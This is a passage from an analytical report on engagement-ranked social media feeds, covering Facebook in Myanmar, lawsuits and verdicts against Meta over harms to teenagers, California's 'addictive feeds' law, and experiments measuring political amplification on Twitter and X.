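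In 2020 Facebook staff looked into a video featuring Wirathu, whom the company had banned two years earlier, and found that more than 70% of its views came from automatic suggestions after other videos. This is direct evidence about recommendations in Myanmar, but it concerns one video, three years after the attacks.

Much of the rest of Amnesty's case relies on internal research about other countries or about Facebook as a whole. For example, the 2016 presentation on extremist groups was about Germany. This research shows that the company had reason to expect trouble in Myanmar, but it does not show what Burmese feeds contained in August 2017.

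### Telling the causes apart

Existing hatred, the army's campaign, poor moderation and engagement ranking could each have contributed to the violence. The evidence for the first three is much stronger than that for ranking.

Facebook could more plausibly have affected whether civilians joined in the 2017 violence, and whether the public supported the army, than whether the army attacked. Soldiers carried out most of the killing under orders, and there is no evidence that their commanders got the idea to attack from Facebook. The violence of 2012 also shows that mass attacks on the Rohingya could happen without Facebook.

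The army could also have reached a large audience without Facebook's ranking. A chronological feed would have shown the commander-in-chief's posts to his followers, and the chain messages of September 2017 spread through private chats, which the News Feed did not rank. Ranking matters more to the reach of the disguised pages and of posts that spread through strangers' comments and shares.

Facebook's ranking system already rewarded engagement, including angry reactions, before the company's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions". If hateful posts drew more reactions than other posts, as the Rohingya plaintiffs allege, the earlier system would have moved them up. The 2018 change can't explain the main attacks, because they happened before it.

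The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed about 15,000 posts from a hardline nationalist Facebook group with 55,000 members and found that activity jumped by about 200% as the August attacks began. This is consistent with the theory that Facebook contributed to the violence, but also with the simpler explanation that people posted more because something terrible was in the news.

Even complete records would not give a single figure for how much each cause contributed, because the causes multiply one another. In an invented example, 10,000 hateful posts get 1,000 views each, or 10 million in total. The army wrote half the posts, a chronological feed would have halved the views of each post, and competent moderators would have removed half the posts before anyone saw them. Removing any one cause cuts the total to 5 million, so each seems responsible for half the views. Removing all three leaves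 1.25 million.

Only Facebook could supply the real numbers, because it could tell from its logs who saw a post and whether they saw it through a page they followed, a friend's share or a recommendation. Outsiders have struggled to get even the posts themselves. The Gambia, which brought the genocide case, asked an American court for material that Facebook had deleted, and Facebook resisted on privacy grounds. A magistrate judge ordered its release in September 2021, saying that Facebook's "taking up the mantle of privacy rights is rich with irony", as quoted in *US judge orders Facebook to release anti-Rohingya content for genocide case*. A district judge overturned the order that December. Facebook has voluntarily given UN investigators data from the military accounts it removed, but no outsider has published a measurement of how much the ranking increased those accounts' reach.

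Amnesty's claim that Facebook contributed "substantially" to the abuses is therefore stronger than existing measurements support. Human rights standards do not require such a measurement, because a company can contribute to an abuse by making it easier for others to commit. By that standard the case against Facebook is strong, mainly because it received so many warnings and had so few people who could read Burmese.

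### What changed

In August 2018, on the day the UN mission published its findings, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow to act" and removed accounts and pages linked to the army, including the commander-in-chief's. Almost 12 million people had followed them. By November, Facebook had 99 native speakers reviewing posts from Myanmar. It reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content there in the third quarter of 2018. It also said its systems had found 63% of the hate speech before anyone reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017, but these percentages exclude any hate speech that nobody found.

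By 2020, Facebook had also weakened the "downstream" term in its ranking for Myanmar. After the army seized power in February 2021, Facebook banned it from the platform altogether. Amnesty acknowledged that moderation had improved but argued that this was no guarantee against a repetition while Facebook's business still depended on engagement.

Hate speech against the Rohingya continues. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that a year of monitoring found 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok serious enough to call for action. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a surge in online hate in the Southeast Asian countries where refugees now live, as social media companies cut back on moderation.

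### The lawsuits

The Gambia's case was against Myanmar, and the International Court of Justice has no power to rule on a company. In 2021, a Rohingya refugee brought a class action against Meta in the United States, seeking at least $150 billion. A district court dismissed it because it was filed too late.

On 28 April 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that Section 230 barred the claims. That American law protects online companies from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs had argued that they were suing over a defective design, which rewarded people for hateful posts and then amplified those posts. The judges replied that under the court's earlier decisions, choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing, even when an algorithm does it.

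The plaintiffs also complained that users could report posts only through an English-language tool. That argument might have had a better chance, because the same court had allowed a claim about reporting tools against Twitter in 2025. But the plaintiffs barely mentioned it in their appeal, so they lost the right to rely on it.

All three judges wrote or joined separate opinions saying the court had stretched Section 230 too far, and two of them urged it to reconsider whether the law covers recommendations. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Because the suit failed before trial, no American court has tested the evidence about ranking.

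A similar case in Kenya has got slightly further. Abrham Meareg, an Ethiopian, says that Facebook promoted posts calling for the murder of his father, a chemistry professor, during the country's civil war. The posts included his father's photograph and home address, and Meareg says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove them but it did nothing. Attackers shot his father dead outside the family home in late 2021. Meareg sued in 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, they want a $2.4 billion fund for victims.

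Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected this argument, partly because moderators working in Kenya had handled Ethiopian content, and allowed the case to proceed. The court had not heard the case by late August 2026, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). Section 230 does not bind Kenyan judges, so a full hearing could examine how Facebook ranked the posts about Meareg's father.

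## Instagram, teenagers and the American court cases

American courts have examined Meta's treatment of teenagers far more closely than its role in Myanmar. In 2026 two juries found against the company, a judge in New Mexico ruled that its design harms young people, and Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with most states. Much of the evidence concerns Instagram, which began ranking its feed in 2016. Teenagers who use social media heavily tend to have worse mental health. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference social media causes, and few of their studies isolate the effect of ranking.

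### What Meta's researchers found

Meta's research on teenagers became public in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the documents Frances Haugen had leaked. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A 2020 presentation gave the figure as 32%.

Meta published some of the slides with its own notes and objected to the wording. The researchers had asked about Instagram's effect only if a girl had already said she had a problem with her body image, so the result doesn't apply to all teenage girls. If half of all teenage girls had such a problem, for example, Instagram would have made it worse for 16% of them. About 150 girls answered the question, out of a few thousand Instagram users in the survey, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

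Meta also pointed out that the survey covered twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that on the other eleven, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt. A separate survey covered more than 2,500 British and American teenagers. Among those who had thought about suicide, 13% of the British and 6% of the Americans traced the thoughts to Instagram. Meta replied that this was about 1% of everyone in the survey.

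These corrections are fair, although Meta's own researchers wrote the headline the company objected to. The larger weakness is that the surveys asked teenagers to judge what had caused their feelings, which people do badly. This weakness applies equally to the eleven results Meta preferred.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta brought out more of this research. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes these internal documents, among others:

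| Date | Internal finding |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex |
| May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| October 2020 | An employee writes that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors |
| August 2022 | Over one week, 18.3% of teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used Instagram at hours likely to displace sleep |
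| June 2023 | "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" |

The 18.3% figure describes behaviour, not a diagnosis, and it doesn't show which part of Instagram produced the behaviour. But if the rate was the same among the roughly 195,000 New Mexico teenagers who used Instagram each month in early 2024, about 36,000 of them showed it.

A later internal Meta study, reported by Reuters in October 2025, came closer to measuring what the feed showed to vulnerable teenagers. Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then checked a sample of the posts each had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of the posts were close to eating-disorder content, such as posts that dwelt on or judged body shape, compared with 3.3% for the rest. Meta's researchers noted that they couldn't tell which came first. Unhappy teenagers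 may look for such posts, the posts may make them unhappy, or both. A feed that ranks by engagement would strengthen the pattern in each case.

### Reconstructing Molly Russell's feed

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her family did not know what she had been looking at on Instagram and Pinterest. It took them almost five years to find out, and they did so mainly because a coroner investigated her death.

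The inquest ended in September 2022. It heard that in her last six months Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 (13%, or nearly 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions of more images about depression. A Meta executive told the inquest that most of the Instagram posts shown in court were safe for teenagers to see, and apologised for some that had broken the company's rules.

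The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and that the platforms' algorithms had led to binges of such posts, some of which she had not asked for.

The records showed only the part of Molly's feed that she responded to, and nobody could establish what she would have seen on an unranked feed. One death can't show how common such feeds are. But the case illustrates how personalisation hides harm, because her parents lived in the same house and used the same apps, yet saw none of what she was shown. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has since allowed the communications regulator, Ofcom, to demand this kind of data from a platform when a coroner investigates a child's death.

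### The dispute over cause

The best-known evidence for scepticism comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who in 2019 analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt replied that the analysis combined social media with television and computers, and boys with girls. They found a considerably stronger link when they looked only at girls and social media.

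Part of the disagreement is about how to express the same data. According to the state survey in the New Mexico case, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If half of all students were heavy users by this measure, and 30% of the lighter users had symptoms, then about 41% of the heavy users would have them. Most parents would consider that gap of 11 percentage points serious, yet heavy use would explain only about 1.3% of the variation in who has symptoms.

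Neither figure shows cause, because depression may lead teenagers to use their phones more. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random to use social media less. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some American adults to give up Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson reviewed 27 experiments and found an average effect of almost the same size, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed day-long experiments with ones lasting several weeks, which more often show a benefit.

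According to court filings that became public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta experiment felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and says it did so because the method was flawed.

These experiments mostly involve adults, and they take one person off a platform while that person's friends stay on. A teenager who quits alone may lose contact with friends, so the experiments can't show what would happen if a whole school quit.

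The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, reviewed the research in a December 2023 report. They concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, although social media could harm some teenagers and help others. The psychologist Candice Odgers has argued similarly against Haidt's claim that phones caused an epidemic.

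In New Mexico, Meta's expert witnesses took this position, and the judge rejected it as too restrictive. He preferred witnesses who had weighed all the evidence together, including Twenge and the health scientist Zachary Ward. Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media, or one in ten of all children that age. By these figures, about half of all the children had some concern, so the definition must have been broad.

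The usual formula for an estimate of this kind is

share of cases caused = *p*(*R*−1) / [1 + *p*(*R*−1)]

where *p* is the share of people exposed and *R* is how many times likelier they are to have the condition. If half of teenagers are heavy users and are 36% likelier to be depressed, heavy use causes 15% of cases. This assumes that social media causes the whole gap. If half of the gap exists because unhappy teenagers use their phones more, the answer falls to about 8%. Ward adjusted for the other factors that the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

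Critics who say the courts have gone beyond the evidence are therefore right about precise figures such as Ward's. But a civil court doesn't require the certainty that a scientific review does. Under New Mexico law, something can be a cause of harm if it combines with other causes to produce the harm and is a significant link to it.

### Ranking or use as such

Most of this research measures time on social media, so it can't show whether ranking causes the harm. One study suggests that much of the harm doesn't depend on ranking. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times, starting in 2004, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Most of these colleges got Facebook before it had a News Feed. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that students compared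 themselves unfavourably with others, which people can also do on a chronological feed.

Notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed with no last page) would keep some teenagers awake whatever the order of the posts, but a feed that predicts what they will watch probably keeps them up longer.

Ranking matters more where the harm depends on who sees what, as with Russell's binges, the 10.5% figure from Meta's study, and the recommendation of teenagers' accounts to adults. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, told the New Mexico court that the product matches people with their interests so well that it will also lead a user interested in young girls to girls' accounts. This is a serious case of the proxy problem, because software that predicts which accounts a user will engage with treats a predator's interest like any other.

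No published experiment is known to have given teenagers ranked or unranked feeds at random and measured their mental health. Meta could run one.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and Santa Fe

American plaintiffs have to get around Section 230, the law that defeated the Rohingya refugees' claims. In the cases about teenagers, they have mostly done so by suing over a product's design or what the company said about it, rather than over particular posts.

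The Los Angeles case was the first of thousands of similar claims by individuals to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the apps had left her addicted, anxious and depressed. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The judge told jurors not to hold the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube, liable for what other people had posted. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half of it to punish the companies. Meta was to pay 70% of the total. It blamed her troubles on other parts of her life and said it would appeal.

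The jury heard about autoplay, notifications, beauty filters and infinite scroll as well as recommendations. Its verdict concerned one woman and did not single out ranking.

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had decided that Meta broke New Mexico's consumer protection law. This part of the case concerned what Meta had told people about its platforms' risks. The judge asked jurors to count the under-18s who would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of those risks. The jurors settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The scientific dispute matters less to this verdict, because a company can mislead people about a risk even when its exact size is unknown.

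Not all of these cases have succeeded. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### Why the New Mexico judge left the algorithms alone

After the jury's verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the New Mexico case without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. Meta compared the case to one about a polluting factory, arguing that a court could make the factory stop its emissions and clean up the existing harm, but could not close it or take over production. In his ruling of 6 August 2026, Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, treating the platforms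 as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications make a product that is "irresistibly compelling" to many users, and that content recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million on top of the jury's penalty, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed 15 years of funding, but he allowed five and reduced the sum further because other companies had contributed to the harm.

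Yet he granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", and gave several reasons.

Biedscheid called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and compared granting them to putting the factory into receivership. Arvind Narayanan had testified for the state that Meta could rank for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods. These are reasonable aims, but a judge could not tell from them what would count as compliance.

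He also thought the requested order would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. He had already ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the lawsuit. But he distinguished holding Meta responsible for the effects of its design, which is its own conduct, from ordering it to change how it displays other people's posts, which would directly alter what users see.

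The last reason was competition. Biedscheid had power over only one company, Meta. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers said they used YouTube every day and 57% said they used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Making Meta remove features that the whole industry uses would have risked damaging the company while its users moved to rivals. Biedscheid said such rules should come from legislators or regulators.

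His orders therefore depended largely on how close each feature was to the content:

| Feature | What the judge ordered for under-18s |
|---|---|
| Ranking of posts | No change |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Notifications | None from 10pm to 7am or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connections |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
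| Time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together |
| Recommending their accounts to unconnected adults | Banned |

The time limit works out at three hours a day, so it will affect only the heaviest users. In Meta's data, the top 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform.

The ban on recommending teenagers' accounts shows that a court can restrict a recommender system when it can state the rule precisely. Biedscheid could tell whether Meta had obeyed the ban, which did not restrict the posts in the feed. The state might have answered the charge of vagueness by asking for something equally definite, such as a chronological feed by default for under-18s, but his other objections would still have applied.

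The judge ordered Meta to give teenagers information rather than change the feed. Meta must show teenagers a weekly banner linking to safety advice, and new teenage users must see a daily screen for their first month, covering subjects such as rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm. This is a weak remedy for a product he found so hard to resist. More usefully for researchers, Meta must keep its research data library open, and university review boards will decide who qualifies to use it. The orders last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

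### The settlement with the states

Meanwhile, a larger case went to trial on 18 August in federal court in Oakland, California. State attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Instagram and Facebook to make children use them compulsively and of hiding the dangers. Meta tried to stop the case before trial by appealing on Section 230 grounds. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 10 August because, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the law can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued.

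Eight days later Meta settled. The California Attorney General's Office announced the deal for a coalition of 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. The judge approved Meta's agreement with 29 states the same day, after questioning lawyers about the details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The headline figure of $17.1 billion is a maximum. According to a CalMatters report republished by Noozhawk, just over $12 billion is certain, and the rest is due over ten years only if other social media companies settle related claims. Even the full amount would average $1.7 billion a year, about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt".

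Meta also agreed to change its products. San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States* lists a block on use by under-18s between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift, and bans on like counts and cosmetic-surgery filters. The night block will expand to 10pm to 7am only if rival platforms accept similar terms, which deals with the competition problem that had troubled Biedscheid. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) adds a hard cap on daily use.

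The settlement goes further on ranking than the New Mexico order, because a company can agree to things that a court might have no power to impose. Under-18s will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, but the ranked feed will remain the default, and many people never change a setting.

An independent auditor will assess whether the safety features work. The auditor is promised "expansive access to information and resources" and a right to communicate with the attorneys general, according to the announcement quoted in OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Biedscheid had refused to appoint a monitor in New Mexico because the state had not set clear standards for the monitor to apply. An auditor with access to Meta's records could, in principle, compare many teenagers' feeds, which parents and outside researchers can't do.

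All this requires Meta to know who is under 18. Kate Ruane, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Stocktonia that the settlement "will subject all users to invasive age assurance", meaning checks such as face scans or identity documents. Biedscheid had found that age checks were key to protecting teenagers, but that a federal children's privacy law limited the data he could order Meta to collect for these checks.

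### California's law on "addictive feeds"

California's legislature has tried to regulate the feed directly. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. A platform needs a parent's verified consent to give such a feed to someone it knows is a minor. Parents must also be able to limit the time their child spends on it, with one hour a day as the default. The law exempts posts from accounts that the user has expressly asked to see, so a chronological feed of followed accounts remains legal. New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, the same year.

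NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued first. Nelson's (2025) opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* left the rules on feeds standing, because a court would have to examine how each company's feed works. It also blocked a rule that let parents turn off like counts. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the court considered that rule a restriction on content. Biedscheid came close to the opposite view when he ordered like counts hidden in New Mexico, reasoning that hiding them leaves the posts unchanged.

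Meta, TikTok and YouTube then challenged the law separately. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that the limits violated the First Amendment, and noted that California had called social media "an important tool for communication and information sharing". The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court treated content moderation as protected expression but left open whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do.

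On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block the law. His ruling, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), distinguished moderation from personalisation. When a platform bans hate speech, people at the company have made a moral judgement about it. When the feed shows someone cat videos, the software has predicted that this person will watch them, and nobody at the company has decided that cats are good. Davila concluded that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", and that the companies were unlikely to show it was their own speech.

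Banning posts does differ from predicting clicks, but "mirror" is a poor description of an engagement-ranked feed. When Facebook decided to count a significant comment as 30 likes, it changed what people saw even though their interests had not changed. To the argument that employees choose what the software maximises, Davila answered that choosing to maximise engagement does not in itself express a message. That is a better argument than the mirror comparison, because a choice can have large effects without expressing a message.

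Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, criticises the ruling for weakening the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues separately in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that the law interferes with young people's own speech, since recommendations are how they find other people's posts and how others find theirs. This objection would apply even if a feed were not the company's own speech, and it has some force for a teenager with few followers or unsupportive parents.

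The ruling also complicates the companies' defence under Section 230. In a 2024 case about a girl who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video, another federal appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression and so were not protected by Section 230, which covers only other people's content. Many lawyers inferred that a platform that loses Section 230 protection for its ranking should at least gain First Amendment protection. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* says Davila's order casts doubt on this. In the Myanmar case, the Ninth Circuit had treated ranking as publishing other people's posts, which Section 230 protects. Under these two decisions, a company in California may be immune from damages over its ranking while the state can still regulate that ranking.

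Davila also refused to suspend the law while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In a filing on 6 October, California told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported. The law's next stage begins on 1 January 2027, when platforms must start assessing which of their users are minors.

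## Twitter and X: measurements of a political feed

Much of the evidence against Meta came from internal documents that leaked or that lawyers obtained in court. Twitter was more open about its ranking for a time, and its own researchers published a study of which politicians the feed favoured. Outsiders could also run experiments, because the site let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. These studies show fairly clearly that the ranked feed contained angrier political posts and increased the reach of right-wing parties more than that of left-wing ones, but they don't show why it favoured the right. The measurements cover periods before and after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He renamed it X in July 2023.

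### The users who kept the old feed

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. Four years later, this group still included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, who were working for Twitter as staff or consultants, used the group to measure political amplification.

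They compared the holdout with a sample of users on the ranked feed. A user counted as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of posts, such as those by one party's politicians, they then calculated

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw any of the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1

A value of 0% means both groups are equally likely to see the posts, and 100% means people on the ranked feed are twice as likely to see at least one of them. The measure counts the people reached, not the number of posts each person saw.

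The team applied it to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, using posts from April to August 2020. Every major party reached more people through the ranked feed. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained significantly more than its rival on the left. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%.

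Conservatives were in government in Britain but in opposition in Canada, so being in government doesn't explain the pattern. The ranking also didn't favour the extremes. Parties such as Vox in Spain, the AfD in Germany and La France Insoumise generally gained less than moderate parties in the same countries, although the study covered only elected politicians and left out others, such as anonymous extremist accounts.

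Many conservatives believed at the time that Twitter was restricting their reach. These results make it hard to argue that the ranking restricted it overall, but they don't show whether Twitter was fair in deciding which accounts to ban.

### Why parties and politicians gave different answers

When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, the right's advantage disappeared. Some politicians' reach rose by up to 400% and others' fell, but party made no significant difference.

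Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party have two politicians each. On the chronological feed, each politician reaches a different 10% of users, so each party reaches 20%. On the ranked feed, each politician reaches 20%, an amplification of 100%. If the two left-wing politicians now reach the same people, their party still reaches 20% and gains nothing, while if the two right-wing politicians reach different people, their party reaches 40% and gains 100%.

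The study is therefore good evidence that right-wing parties gained more reach as groups, but it doesn't show that an individual right-wing politician could expect a bigger boost than a left-wing one.

The results for American news outlets also depended on which of two independent ratings of political bias Huszár and colleagues used to sort the outlets. With ratings from AllSides, the feed amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the clearest difference was that partisan left outlets had the least amplification, at 10.5%. The two organisations mostly agreed about right-wing outlets but often disagreed about left-wing ones.

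The holdout was also imperfect. Its members saw posts that people on the ranked feed had retweeted, which probably made the measured differences smaller than the true ones. Twitter had also used the holdout's results to adjust its ranking, so the ranked feed of 2020 differed from the one it had introduced in 2016.

Huszár and colleagues did not know why the right gained more from the ranking. They suggested that differences in how parties use Twitter might explain it, but left the cause to further research. Right-wing posts may have drawn more replies and retweets, which the ranking rewarded. Twitter could have tested this by comparing left-wing and right-wing posts that drew similar engagement on the chronological feed. Outsiders could not run this test because the company held the necessary records.

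### Angrier political posts that users did not want

Reach is a poor measure of what the posts were like or whether anyone wanted them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Americans in February 2023 who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

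The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | not asked | −0.17 |
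| Whether the reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A difference of 0.75 is large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political post in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological feed. The differences in hostility and in how readers felt about the other side were much smaller. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the posts, and its ratings showed the same pattern.

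Readers reported slightly more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier, since platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

Participants had chosen whom to follow, so the chronological feed already reflected some of their preferences, and the ranked feed was angrier than the chronological one. The last row of the table shows that participants wanted the ranked feed's political posts less than the chronological feed's, which suggests that they didn't simply prefer the angriest posts by the accounts they followed. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. This is close to the potato-chip problem in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where people keep consuming something they would rather not have in front of them. Participants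 may have understated their taste for political fights, but they rated the ranked feed's posts slightly higher overall.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant. They gave a post 1 point if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and made readers happier.

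Almost all of the improvement, however, came from showing readers less of what they disliked from the other side. The new feed had fewer posts by political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards opponents as before. A conservative, for example, would see fewer liberals insulting conservatives but about as many conservatives insulting liberals. Asking people what they want could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

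Many posts tied on the same score, and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile post, hostility fell a great deal and the feed did not become more one-sided. This small change seems promising, but the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already picked half of them. A platform would have thousands, probably including more civil posts by political opponents.

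The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and they rated every post instead of scrolling past some. The audit recorded how people felt just after reading each post, not whether the feeling lasted.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either "For you", which X ranks, or "Following", which was then chronological. They did not need X's cooperation. Participants spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

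Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure what happened when some people started using the ranked feed and others stopped.

Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one differed from those who stayed in several ways:

| Outcome | Effect of switching to the ranked feed |
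|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 percentage points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 points |
| Had a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 points |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points |

A combined index of all the questions about policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. The true effect on any single question could plausibly be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The combined index is stronger evidence, because chance alone would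 produce a shift that large in only about one experiment in 250.

Party loyalty did not change, and neither did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other. Seven weeks may be too short to change such settled feelings. However, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, slightly reduced affective polarisation by using a browser extension to re-rank feeds on X and two other sites.

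### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Among the 3,759 people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on political opinions. Undoing the shift would have lowered the combined index by about 0.12, but the index rose by 0.02, well within the margin of error. This group was three times as large as the other group, so a small sample can't explain the result.

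Gauthier and colleagues found part of the explanation in the accounts people followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. The researchers found that a chronological feed would show these users 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed participants who had stayed on it throughout. Someone who leaves the ranked feed after several years still follows the accounts they found through it.

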